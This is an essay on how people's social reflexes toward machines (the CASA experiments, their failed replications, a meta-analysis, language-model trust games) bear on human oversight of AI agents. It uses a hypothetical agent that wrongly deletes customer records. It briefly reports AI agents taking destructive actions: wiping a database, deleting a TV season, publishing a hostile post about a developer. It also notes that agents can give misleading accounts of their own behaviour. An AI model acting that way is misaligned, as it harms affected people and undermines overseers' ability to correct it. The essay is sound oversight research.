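# Human social reflexes toward AI agents and their effect on oversight

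## What human oversight of agents requires, and where social responses enter

People often treat computers, robots and AI systems in ways they otherwise reserve for other people. They thank a voice assistant, argue with a chatbot or get angry at a program that has lost their work, even though they know it is software. Research on these responses goes back to the 1990s and the "Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA) thesis, which holds that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", in the words of *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000). The responses have more serious consequences now that companies run AI agents that edit files, send messages and spend money, and rely on people to catch the agents' mistakes. A supervisor who feels sorry for an agent, or insulted by it, may oversee it differently from one who sees it as a faulty appliance.

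*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. People monitor the system and intervene when their professional judgment, a rule or the law calls for it. Someone who merely happens to be present does not count, because oversight must be someone's task. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm rarer or less severe.

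### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as editing files or posting online, with little human direction. A plain chatbot only answers queries. If a user asks it how to clear duplicate entries out of a customer database, it returns instructions that somebody must then follow. An agent given the same request and a login picks the entries and deletes them itself. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, names updating a customer database and making a payment as actions that bring new risks.

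Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. No person has to act before an agent's mistake takes effect, unless somebody builds in that step, for instance as a request for approval.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. Staufer and colleagues used a narrower definition to choose the 30 products whose features they documented as of the end of 2025. A system had to work without continuous input from its user, pursue a broad goal by making at least three calls to other programs on its own, have write access to a computer, and handle loosely specified tasks. Even under a narrower definition,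 a single product can be both a chatbot and an agent. ChatGPT Agent uses one chat window both to give plain answers and to act on live websites, and users may not anticipate which requests will set off real actions.

An agent also includes the software around its language model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates the model from this software, the "harness", which handles memory, credentials and approval steps. When an agent deletes the wrong thing, the fault may lie in the model's decision or in the harness, which may have supplied a login that should not have allowed deletion.

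### Operator, overseer and affected outsider

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the people involved. A garden machinery retailer assigns an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database. The IT manager connects the agent to the database, and a customer service clerk who knows many of the customers has the job of approving its work. One customer, a woman who bought a mower last spring, shares a surname and an address with her mother.

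The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and can change or stop it. The retailer is the operator, and acts through its IT manager, who can read the logs, rewrite the agent's instructions, narrow its permissions and shut it off. (Terms differ between authors. Zhu and Cai call the party that grants the goal and the authority the "delegator", and keep "human operator" for someone who approves or takes over on its behalf.)

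The clerk is the overseer, meaning anyone whose task is to review, approve or stop what an agent does. An overseer sees what the product displays, which may not be much. Staufer and colleagues found detailed traces of actions and reasoning in 10 of the 30 products they examined, and only summarised reasoning in another six. In five of the 30, users could not easily step in after sending a request until the agent had finished.

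*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes overseers from users, because the person using a system may not be the one responsible for supervising it. With agents, one person often has both roles. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who must grant permissions, judge each step and foresee what might go wrong while trying to do their own work.

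The woman with the mower is an affected outsider, someone an agent acts on but who neither runs nor supervises it. She cannot see its logs. She learns of the deletion when the retailer cannot find her warranty, and she may never learn that an agent was involved, because 21 of the 30 products in the index had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. She cannot pause the agent or restore her record, but she can complain in private or in public, as a maintainer of the matplotlib software library did in early 2026 after an agent published a hostile blog post about him. Zhu and Cai argue that people in her position need notice, a way to contest what happened, and an institution that has to answer them.

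### Six checks on misconduct

Misconduct by an agent means any action, regardless of intent, that goes against its instructions, exceeds its authority or harms someone. People can check it in six ways: by noticing the fault, stopping the agent, correcting what it did, reporting it, holding someone responsible, and withdrawing the system. Any of these checks can fail while the others work.

The retailer's agent first presents a plan to merge duplicate customers and delete the surplus entries. The clerk reasonably approves it, but the agent's matching rule treats any two people with the same surname and address as one customer. The clerk notices the error only twenty minutes later, after recognising a name in the list of deletions and remembering that a mother and daughter share that surname and address. Zhu and Cai explain that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in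 its details, but may also miss the step that matters if shown hundreds of them.

Next, the clerk has to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of the 30 products, and none for four that run autonomously. Some business platforms offer only a switch that halts every agent at once, which makes using it a much bigger decision for the clerk. A stop control is also useless when an agent acts faster than a person can respond. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then produced an apology.

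To *correct* the fault, someone must restore the lost records and repair the rule that led to the deletions. The clerk can tell the agent that relatives at one address are separate customers, and the agent may comply for the rest of the session. A lasting repair probably belongs in the standing instructions or the permissions, which the IT manager controls. Restoring the records depends on a backup, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, October 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition.

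*Reporting* counts as a check of its own. If the clerk restores the records and tells nobody, the IT manager has no reason to change the matching rule, the vendor learns nothing, and next month's run deletes the same people again. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects single outputs; in the systemic layer, developers look for patterns across many tasks; and in the compliance layer, officers enforce rules and contracts. The clerk works in real time and sees one bad run, so somebody has to pass the information on before anyone can see a pattern. An outsider can report too, and the woman with the missing warranty might well do so before the clerk notices anything.

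*Holding someone responsible* means deciding which person or organisation must answer for the loss. The retailer gave the agent the right to delete, the clerk approved the plan, and the vendor supplied the software. Holding the agent responsible would achieve nothing, since it cannot pay compensation or lose a job. People can easily blame the clerk, who was nearest, and Gaube and colleagues warn against arrangements that give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the power to do it. Responsibility is also harder to assign for business agents because, as Staufer and colleagues describe, the vendor cannot anticipate every use and the company that deploys the agent cannot inspect the underlying model.

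Finally, the operator can *withdraw* the system. Unlike the clerk's stop, which ended one run, this takes the agent out of service, either altogether or for one kind of work. The IT manager might revoke the agent's right to delete and let it only propose deletions. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist overrides one wrong reading of a scan, while the clinical lead suspends the AI tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor.

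European law covers part of this list. *Article 14* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people who oversee a "high-risk" system be able to detect anomalies, override or reverse its output, stop it, and decide not to use it in a particular situation. Those powers correspond to noticing, correcting, stopping and a small-scale form of withdrawal. The Act covers reports of serious incidents in a separate section. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, legislators have moved them from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another. A tool that tidies a retailer's customer list would probably fall outside the high-risk class anyway.

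### Where social responses enter

A person's feelings toward an agent can affect how they interpret its log and whether they press the stop button, though not whether the log exists or the button works. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, successful oversight depends on overseers interpreting signs of trouble correctly, and their prior beliefs and the perceived downsides of stepping in affect how they do so. Overseers must also be willing to act, which the framework counts as part of their capability, alongside authority and skill.

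Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. A clerk who sees an odd deletion and thinks the agent must have had its reasons is anthropomorphising it. A social reflex is a response people normally give to other people, but which someone gives to a machine without having decided to treat it as a person and while knowing it is a machine. A clerk shows a social reflex when he softens a complaint to the agent even though he believes it has no feelings to hurt. Anthropomorphism and social reflexes often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Someone can call an agent stubborn and still switch it off without hesitation, while a person who denies that it has any inner life may feel rude interrupting it.

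Some behaviour that looks like a social reflex is deliberate. People may say "please" to an agent because their children are listening or because they believe that polite requests get better results, and they could give these reasons if asked.

Instructions to agents can be hard to tell apart from social responses because people control agents through ordinary language. "No, those are two different people" sounds like half of an argument, but it corrects the agent's behaviour, much as changing a setting would. Ordinary language is an imperfect means of control, however. Zhu and Cai point out that "Handle my travel" sets no spending limit, and they want an agent's authority written into limits that software can enforce. A rough test for an instruction is whether it tells the agent anything about what to do next. "You should be ashamed of yourself" doesn't indicate which records to keep. "Why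 did you delete her?" could be a reproach or an attempt at diagnosis, though a weak one, since agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, as Mitchell and colleagues note. Readers of a transcript often can't tell which the writer intended, so any count of angry messages to agents needs some caution.

Weak oversight also has causes that aren't social. Automation bias is accepting an automated system's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, uses a formal definition from Mosier and colleagues that also covers overlooking a problem because the automation raised no alarm. People can over-trust an autopilot or a spreadsheet in this way even if it doesn't resemble a person. Approval fatigue is ceasing to read an agent's requests for permission because there are so many. A clerk who clicks "approve" for the 300th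 time may be acting out of trust in a good record, tiredness, pressure from a queue of waiting customers, or reluctance to second-guess something that writes like a colleague. Of these, only the reluctance is social. The cause matters because fewer and better-chosen prompts would help a tired clerk but might do nothing for a deferential one.

A social reflex toward an agent could help or hinder oversight. *Rethinking personhood and agency* lists thanks to voice assistants, sympathy for robotic pets and frustration with computers as instances of one habit of applying social norms to machines. *Beyond the Machine*, a review of anthropomorphism in AI, likewise argues that humanlike features prompt judgments about trustworthiness and moral agency, and with them a sense of both threat and opportunity. A clerk who feels some sympathy may accept the agent's apology and let it carry on. A clerk who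 feels cheated may go through the log line by line, tell the whole office and demand that the IT manager remove the agent. But anger can also misdirect a complaint. If the woman with the mower is furious with "the bot", she may complain loudly, which helps reporting, yet direct the complaint at the agent, the one party that cannot compensate her, and overlook the retailer that gave it its permissions. The same reflex can strengthen one check and weaken another, so whether it helps oversight depends on which check is being considered.

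## Why people respond socially to machines they know are machines

Much of the evidence for the CASA thesis comes from laboratory experiments that Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, ran with colleagues in the 1990s. In each experiment, they took a finding from social psychology about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the finding still held.

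### The founding experiments

In the best-known of these experiments, *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people go easy on a computer that asks about itself, as they do on a person who does the same. Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrate the idea with a phone call. If one of them called a reader to ask about Reeves and Nass's book, the reader would probably say it was fine, but might be harsher if somebody else called.

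Two experiments were run with 30 people each. Participants worked at a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, gave them a multiple-choice test and then marked it. Everyone received the same score, eight out of twelve. The computer also displayed praise for its own teaching, to make clear what a polite answer would be. Participants then rated the session on 21 scales, for qualities such as competence, friendliness and fairness. In each experiment, ten people gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer elsewhere, and ten on paper.

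People who rated the computer on that same computer gave the most favorable ratings. In the text-only version, they gave it an average score of 5.6 on scales from 1 to 9, compared with 4.5 from people who answered on a second, identical machine. Their ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies, because honest opinions tend to vary more. A gap of more than a point is very large for social psychology, and with only ten people in each group, it could easily be an overestimate.

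Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested whether people would change their minds for a computer. They asked 56 students to rank 12 objects by their value to someone stranded in a desert. Each student then compared rankings with a computer. The experimenters had derived the computer's ranking from the student's own, so that it differed from every student's by the same amount. They told half the students that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were working as individuals. Within each half, they told some students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that they would be evaluated only on their own work.

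The shared evaluation affected everything the researchers measured, while the team label affected none of it. Students who expected to share the computer's evaluation felt more like part of a team, found its information better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its ranking, although every student had read the same text from it. Later summaries sometimes attribute these effects to the team label. Students had a practical reason to listen to a partner whose mark they would share, so the shift in rankings is weaker evidence of a social response than it first appears. Practical motives are less able to explain why they found the same text friendlier.

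Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, measured how much work people did for a computer rather than their opinions. The 76 participants first used a computer to look up information and got either very useful or mediocre results. For a second, seemingly unrelated task, half of them stayed at the same computer and half moved to an identical one. The computer asked for help building a colour palette, and participants could compare as many or as few colours as they liked.

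When the computer had given useful results, people who stayed at it completed 11.0 comparisons on average, against 5.9 for those who moved to another, and made fewer mistakes. When the results had been mediocre, those who stayed made more mistakes than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass called retaliation. This second result helps rule out the possibility that the first occurred because changing machines breaks people's concentration. If that were the reason, staying should have improved the work in both cases. The published report is very short, and some of its test statistics are too large to match the significance levels given with them, so it is safer to rely on the averages than on the tests.

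*The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) reports that when researchers explained the experiments afterwards, participants insisted they would never respond socially to a computer and strongly denied that they had just been polite or grateful to one. The researchers had recruited people with long experience of e-mail and word processing, who were unlikely to misunderstand what a computer is.

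### Explaining a response that people deny

Nass and Moon explained these results as mindlessness, a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer for acting on a few familiar signals while ignoring others that matter. People practise some social routines, which psychologists call social scripts, so often that they can follow them without thinking. A computer gives some of the signals that normally come from a person. It uses words, its responses depend on what the user did earlier, and it does jobs that people used to do, such as teaching. These signals set off a script, and the user's attention narrows to whatever fits it. The user still knows that the machine has no feelings to hurt, but doesn't stop to apply that knowledge.

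Reeves and Nass add an evolutionary argument. Human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures, and mostly other people, behaved socially, and a few decades of computing is far too little time to have changed them. If they are right, everyone should respond socially to computers, however much experience they have.

Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism, the obvious alternative explanation, but they defined it narrowly as a sincere belief that the computer deserves human treatment. The explanation was easy to dismiss because hardly any educated computer user holds that belief. People can also attribute human traits to a machine quickly and without any settled belief, and they may do so even if they deny that it deserves human treatment.

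The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three factors make people anthropomorphise more. The first is their knowledge of other people, which they fall back on when they know little about the thing in front of them. The second is the wish to predict, since behaviour that looks random becomes easier to anticipate once someone reads an intention into it. The third is the desire for company, which makes lonely people more likely to see a machine as a companion. Unlike the mindlessness account, this one predicts large differences between people and situations. For example, a clerk whose agent behaves erratically should anthropomorphise it more than one whose agent does the same job every day. The founding experiments can't distinguish between the two accounts, because researchers compared group averages without examining which individuals responded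 most.

People might also be polite to a program because they have its programmer in mind, which would be reasonable. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. They gave all participants an identical session at a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people normally think of the programmer anyway, the two groups should have behaved the same, but Johnson and Gardner report that they behaved differently. Johnson and Gardner add that participants who used two computers usually assumed that one person had written the software for both, yet still treated the machines differently. These findings make the programmer an unlikely explanation, at least for the computers of the 1990s.

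A more awkward possibility is that participants did what they thought the experimenters wanted. The researchers took precautions against this in the text-only politeness experiment. The computer called itself "this computer", never "I", and its text avoided any hint of emotion. Each participant rated the tutor in only one place, so they had no second condition to compare. The computer's self-praise encouraged kind answers, but it did so equally in every group, so it can't explain a difference between groups. People at the original machine may still have felt more closely watched.

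The denials are weaker evidence for mindlessness than they seem. People are often poor judges of why they did something. It is also embarrassing to tell an experimenter that one was being nice to a computer, so people may deny it because that is the socially acceptable answer.

Experiments that vary what people believe about their partner are also hard for mindlessness to explain. If a few signals set off the whole script regardless of belief, people should treat a computer and a person alike whenever the signals are the same. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had participants hold a structured text conversation with what they believed was either a computer or a person. According to Johnson and Gardner's summary, everyone made some effort to build a relationship, but those who believed they were talking to a person made considerably more. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006)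 similarly found that participants tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they thought was human. Knowing that the partner is a machine therefore seems to weaken the social response, even if it doesn't remove it.

### Repeating the experiments

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports the first exact replication of the politeness experiment, nearly thirty years after the original. The participants were 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, with an average age of just under 23. The study used the original scripts, with the same 20 facts, fixed marks and on-screen self-praise, and left out only the paper questionnaire. After the session, 74 participants rated the computer on the machine they had used, and 58 rated it on an identical machine in the next room.

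The average rating was 5.7 in both groups. The ratings also varied about equally within each group, so there was no sign of white lies either. Heyselaar had chosen the sample size to detect a medium-sized difference, so a small one could have gone unnoticed, but one as large as the original would almost certainly have been detected. The result is also somewhat at odds with the idea that the first participants were only pleasing the experimenters. If the script contained hints about the desired answer, students in 2022 should have received the same hints.

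Heyselaar concludes that people no longer treat desktop computers as social actors, but also notes that people now tend to assume all computers are connected. Participants who gave their ratings in the next room may therefore have thought that the first machine had access to them, and been as polite as those who gave their ratings on the first machine. The scores are consistent with this explanation, since both groups scored about as high as the polite group in the original experiment (5.6), while the candid group in that experiment scored 4.5. This comparison is weak evidence because the experiments were three decades apart and in different countries, but the explanation remains possible. Repeating the experiment with participants who know that the second machine is offline would help to settle the question.

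Most other attempts have not found the effect either. In 2018, Carolus and colleagues ran a similar test with smartphones and 108 people. Participants rated a phone no more kindly on the phone itself than on another one the experimenters supplied, though they were somewhat harsher when they used their own phone. FORRT, an open-science network, keeps a register of replications. Its only entry for the politeness finding of Nass, Moon and Carney is a 2020 experiment with robots, recorded as a failure. In that experiment, 107 German students chatted with a humanoid robot for a minute and a half, then rated it aloud to the same robot, a different robot or a tablet. The ratings did not differ significantly.

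The finding on reciprocity has not held up well either. Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, gave students a computer that was either helpful or unhelpful in the desert task, and counted how many sets of colours they ranked for it as a favour. Among the 54 people in the analysis, helpfulness made no significant difference. Agreeable people even did fewer favours for the helpful computer, against the researchers' expectations. However, the study did not exactly repeat Fogg and Nass's experiment. Nobody changed machines, so it lacked the comparison they had relied on. The number of favours also varied so much from person to person that a moderate effect would have been hard to see in groups of 24 and 30.

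Johnson and Gardner revisited the question of teams with 60 students, who worked alone, in a team of people, or in a team that included computers. They gave the teams colours and a rival team to make membership feel real. They found no effect across all 60 students. When they split the sample by experience with computers, the 28 more experienced students responded in the opposite direction from the students in the 1996 study. With a computer on their team, they rated its information lower and moved their answers away from its suggestions.

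Johnson and Gardner still interpret this as a social response, because people sometimes judge a weak member of their own group more harshly than an outsider. They had reason to examine users' experience, since their earlier experiment had found that only experienced users responded favorably to a computer's flattery. But if following a computer teammate and turning against it both count as support for the thesis, it is hard to say what would count against it. The 28 participants were also split across three conditions, leaving about nine in each, fewer than in the original politeness experiment.

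### Novelty, humanlike cues or experience

Heyselaar attributes the mixed record to novelty. In the early 1990s, a computer that praised people or asked them questions was unfamiliar even to those who used one every day. Later experiments that did find social responses used a talking navigation system in 2005, a lost robot asking for help in 2016, and the voice assistant Alexa, all fairly new at the time. Longer studies are consistent with this explanation. Children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks. People who talked to a chatbot over three weeks found it less likable each time.

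Novelty does not explain all the failures, though. Heyselaar counts a text chatbot from 2003 and robots in 2021 as technology that was no longer novel, but few people had talked to either. In the robot experiment on the FORRT register, only five of the 107 students had taken part in a study with a robot before, and the group still showed no politeness effect. Unless researchers decide in advance what counts as novel, they can too easily call a technology familiar because people failed to respond to it.

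Another possible explanation is the number of humanlike cues a system gives. Good evidence shows that cues affect how human a system *seems*. *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models* (2025) measured behaviours such as expressing empathy and saying "I", and confirmed with 1,101 participants that these behaviours predict how humanlike users find a model. Most of the behaviours first appeared only after several exchanges, so a short test would miss them. Cues can also affect attitudes toward a different object. In *CASA renovations* (2025), Ratan, Jang and colleagues found in an online experiment and a field experiment that social cues in a rental app led to warmer attitudes toward the e-scooter that came with it.

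Humanlike cues alone can't explain why the politeness experiment gave different results in the 1990s and 2022. Heyselaar kept the text and layout close to the original, so the cues were nearly the same, but the effect had disappeared. Unless the original result was a fluke, something about the participants or their expectations of computers must have changed. The robot experiment is also a problem for the cue explanation, because a robot that gestures and tells stories about itself has far more humanlike cues than a screen of text.

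Social cues also seem to lose some of their effect when people know they come from a machine. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that participants in emotionally engaging text conversations felt closer to a language model than to a human partner, but only when the researchers had labelled the model as human. *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots* reports an experiment in which people rated a chatbot that gives students feedback as less benevolent than a human teacher. These results show that telling people what they are dealing with changes their response, which we would not expect if people reacted to cues purely mindlessly. Neither result shows that people treat a language model like a mere tool.

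A third explanation is that people's responses depend on their experience with machines. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) revised the thesis on this basis in *Building a Stronger CASA*. When Nass began his experiments, most people had no routines for dealing with a machine that behaved socially, so they used the ones they had for people. They have since had much more practice. Household computer ownership in the United States rose from under 40% in 1997 to over 80% in 2016, and smartphones and voice assistants followed. Gambino and colleagues argue that people have learned separate scripts for machines through this practice, and that they follow these just as mindlessly as the human ones. Someone who barks a command at a voice assistant may just be following such a script, without having thought about whether the assistant has feelings.

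This considerably changes the original thesis. People can still respond to machines without thinking, but no longer necessarily as they would to a person. Gambino and colleagues even suggest that people could begin to apply habits learned with computers to one another.

Their revision fits the failed desktop experiment well. Young adults in 2022 had grown up with questionnaires on screens and had a ready script for filling one in that did not include being polite to the computer. The revision also fits how people's responses change with repeated contact. Gambino and colleagues cite one study in which children's social responses to robots faded over time, and another in which people came to trust a smartphone agent and see it as a partner only over two months. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which people's politeness toward an AI system declined during a single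 interaction, faster than it did between two people.

Of the three explanations, experience probably accounts for most of the pattern. Novelty is largely a lack of experience, and cues help determine which script a person uses. But the experience explanation has two weaknesses. First, Johnson and Gardner found social responses only among more experienced users, and argued that practice makes people less attentive and therefore more likely to fall back on human scripts. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Heyselaar's novelty argument, though the finding is shaky because the groups were small. Second, unless researchers first establish what people's scripts for machines are, they can use the idea to explain almost any result after the fact. Gambino and colleagues accept that this work remains to be done, and recommend open-ended methods and studies over longer periods.

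Another, simpler explanation is that the founding results were partly luck. With ten people in a group, only very large differences reach statistical significance, so experiments that succeed tend to overstate the effect. If the true effect on ratings was always small, the later failures need no special explanation. This would not rule out social responses to machines in general, since politeness in ratings is only one of them, and a 2025 meta-analysis finds that some carry over better than others.

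It is also unclear how far any of this applies to current AI systems. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the original experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas today's chatbots remember their users and adapt to them. An AI agent that someone works with every day is only partly familiar to them, and it produces far more humanlike cues than the tutor of the 1990s. None of the language model experiments described here repeats the original test, in which people rate a machine either on the machine itself or elsewhere.

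### Ratings collected by the agent itself

That test matters most for oversight, because many products ask for feedback in the same window where people use them. Suppose the garden machinery retailer's agent finishes a run by asking the clerk to rate its work from one to five. If people soften the ratings they give to a machine directly, the clerk may give a four to work they actually think deserves a three. The IT manager, who sees only the average, might then leave the agent's permissions unchanged when a franker score would have prompted a closer look. Softer ratings would first weaken reporting, and then decisions about whether to withdraw the system.

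If the original result applied here, the ratings would also bunch together. A mildly annoyed clerk and a seriously worried one might both choose four, and the manager could not see the difference between them or the true average.

This is an inference, since none of these studies tested ratings of an AI agent. The best replication of the politeness experiment also found no softening, and some evidence suggests that people might be more candid with a machine. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), an interview study about a virtual co-host for meetings, one participant expected to be more honest with the co-host because it was "an inanimate being". Aharoni and Fridlund's interviews also suggest that people feel less need to please a computer than a person. But the co-host asked about the meeting, and the politeness rule concerns people who ask about themselves, so people could complain freely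 to an agent about other things and still hold back criticism of its own work.

The retailer could test this at little cost by sending half of its rating requests, chosen at random, through the agent's window and the other half through a plain form from the IT manager, then comparing the scores. The form would have to state that the agent cannot read the answers, or clerks might assume that it can, just as Heyselaar's participants may have assumed that the two computers were connected. It would be better to leave the manager's name off the form, since clerks may want to spare the feelings of the person who installed the agent. In the meantime, the retailer can count how many deleted records its staff had to restore, since that number doesn't depend on how polite the clerks are.

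## Which human responses carry over to artificial agents and which do not

People might carry over several habits from human partners to machines, such as rating them politely, relying on what they say, sharing money with them or feeling guilty about letting them down. These habits would affect oversight in different ways. For example, a clerk who trusts an agent's statements as readily as a colleague's may overlook its faults, and a clerk who feels no guilt toward an agent should find it easier to switch off.

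Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) compared many such responses in the meta-analysis *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, which pools the results of separate studies. They found 162 studies that compared responses to a human partner and to an artificial one under matching conditions, and 146 of these supplied 468 measured differences. The artificial partners included chatbots, robots and virtual characters, some of them secretly controlled by researchers. Both partners had to play the same role and perform equally well, because people might otherwise have trusted the machine less simply because it was worse at the task.

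### Reliance and concern

Zhou and colleagues sorted the responses into 23 types and analysed each separately. They report the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. A value of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Negative values mean people showed less of the response toward the artificial partner. The table lists the six types that matter most for oversight.

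| Response | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Chance that a random person with a human partner scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural trust (relying on the partner or taking a risk on it) | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 | 51% |
| Social alignment (adapting to the partner, including taking its advice) | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 | 50% |
| Prosocial behaviour (such as sharing money) | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 | 68% |
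| Moral engagement (such as feeling guilt) | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 | 60% |
| Attributed agency (seeing the partner as acting intentionally) | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 | 69% |
| Attributed responsibility (giving the partner credit or blame) | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 | 64% |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from g, assuming that scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread. For prosocial behaviour, people who faced a human scored on average 0.65 standard deviations higher than people who faced an agent. If one person is picked at random from each group, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation √2, or about 1.41, times that within each group. Dividing 0.65 by 1.41 gives 0.46, and a normal variable stays below 0.46 standard deviations above its mean about 68% of the time. The person who faced the human is therefore more prosocial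 in about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% if the partner made no difference.

A Bayesian analysis found evidence that behavioural trust and social alignment do not differ between human and artificial partners. The data were about 13 times as likely under no difference as under a difference for behavioural trust, and about 19 times as likely for social alignment. Self-reported trust is less settled. Participants reported slightly less trust in artificial partners (g = −0.11), and although this difference was not significant, a small real gap remains possible.

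Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value machines as much as humans for getting a job done, but not for their own sake. If so, people would rely on an agent about as much as on an equally capable colleague, and would probably miss its errors about as often. But the human and machine partners in the experiments were equally capable. The garden machinery retailer's agent may be far better than any colleague at finding matching addresses and far worse at guessing that a mother and daughter share an address. A clerk who trusts it like a colleague would then trust it too much in the cases that most need checking.

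Because people feel less concern for machines than for humans, they should hesitate less to stop or withdraw a machine than to interrupt or dismiss a person. But g measures only the difference between how people treat machines and how they treat humans, so people could still be quite kind to machines at a value of −0.65. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which participants compensated an artificial player for being left out of Cyberball, an online ball-tossing game, though the effect was smaller than other studies have found for excluded humans.

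### Imagined and live encounters

Some of the averages combine studies with very different results. In nine studies, participants who read about an interaction and imagined taking part attributed much less responsibility to the artificial partner than to the human one (g = −0.63). In three studies with live interactions, the gap was smaller and not significant (g = −0.19). All the imagined-interaction studies were run online and all the live ones in a laboratory, so the setting could also explain the difference. Three studies are also too few to rule out a medium-sized gap in live interactions.

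Ratings of rapport, empathy and similar qualities followed the same pattern. Artificial partners were rated much lower than humans when people imagined the encounter (−0.71), but about the same when people dealt with them directly (0.08). People who imagine an encounter rely mostly on their general opinion of machines, because they can't respond to what the partner does. Surveys that ask whom people would blame for an agent's mistake may therefore not predict well whom they would blame after working with the agent all week.

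How people meet the partner also seems to matter. They saw artificial partners as far less capable of intentional action than humans when they met face to face (−1.25), but the gap was much smaller and not significant when they interacted through a computer (−0.37). People normally supervise AI agents through a screen, so the smaller figure is probably more relevant.

People may also feel less responsible when a machine could have acted instead. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who worked alongside a virtual agent felt less responsible for the outcome if the agent could act, although their brain activity showed that they were tracking their own actions more closely. A clerk might likewise feel that an agent shares responsibility for a bad deletion, even though the agent can't be held accountable.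 Zhou and colleagues have the opposite worry, that people paired with agents will be held too accountable because others assign so little accountability to the machine. Both could happen in the same office if a manager blames a clerk who feels less responsible because of the agent.

When the two sides had opposing goals, participants were more satisfied after dealing with a machine than with a person (0.49, from six studies). In cooperative interactions, satisfaction hardly differed. Perhaps losing to a machine, or refusing it something, is less unpleasant, though the meta-analysis did not test why. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a customer who disputes a bill with a company's AI agent might be less annoyed, and less inclined to complain, than after the same dispute with an employee.

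Deception in experiments could make people's responses to humans and machines look more alike than they are. To keep everything else equal, researchers often have all participants interact with a computer but tell some of them that a person controls it. *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* (2025) reports that 19 of the 20 studies in another meta-analysis used this kind of deception. If participants don't believe the story, both groups think they are dealing with a machine and respond alike. Some of the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled also used pretend humans, so the near-zero results for trust deserve some caution. But disbelief would also have shrunk the gaps in generosity and guilt, and those remained clear.

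### Language models as partners

Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, and none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. Their figures therefore describe how people respond to older systems, mostly in a single session. More recent experiments have paired people with language models in economic games, in which participants' choices determine how much money they and others earn.

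Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five such games online. ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of a participant, who received the resulting money. An ungenerous choice therefore cost a real person money, whereas in many earlier studies people may have kept money from a computer simply because a computer cannot spend it.

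Participants trusted and cooperated less when ChatGPT was deciding for the other side than when a human was. In a trust game, 62% of their choices showed trust with ChatGPT, compared with 74% with a human. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate, participants cooperated 49% of the time with ChatGPT and 56% with a human.

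The drop in trust is about a quarter of a standard deviation, larger than expected from the meta-analysis. The design may have exaggerated it, because participants gave separate answers for a human partner and for ChatGPT, and being asked for both encourages people to distinguish between them. In another version, participants gave a single answer without knowing whether the other person had handed the decision to ChatGPT. They behaved about as they did toward humans, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT.

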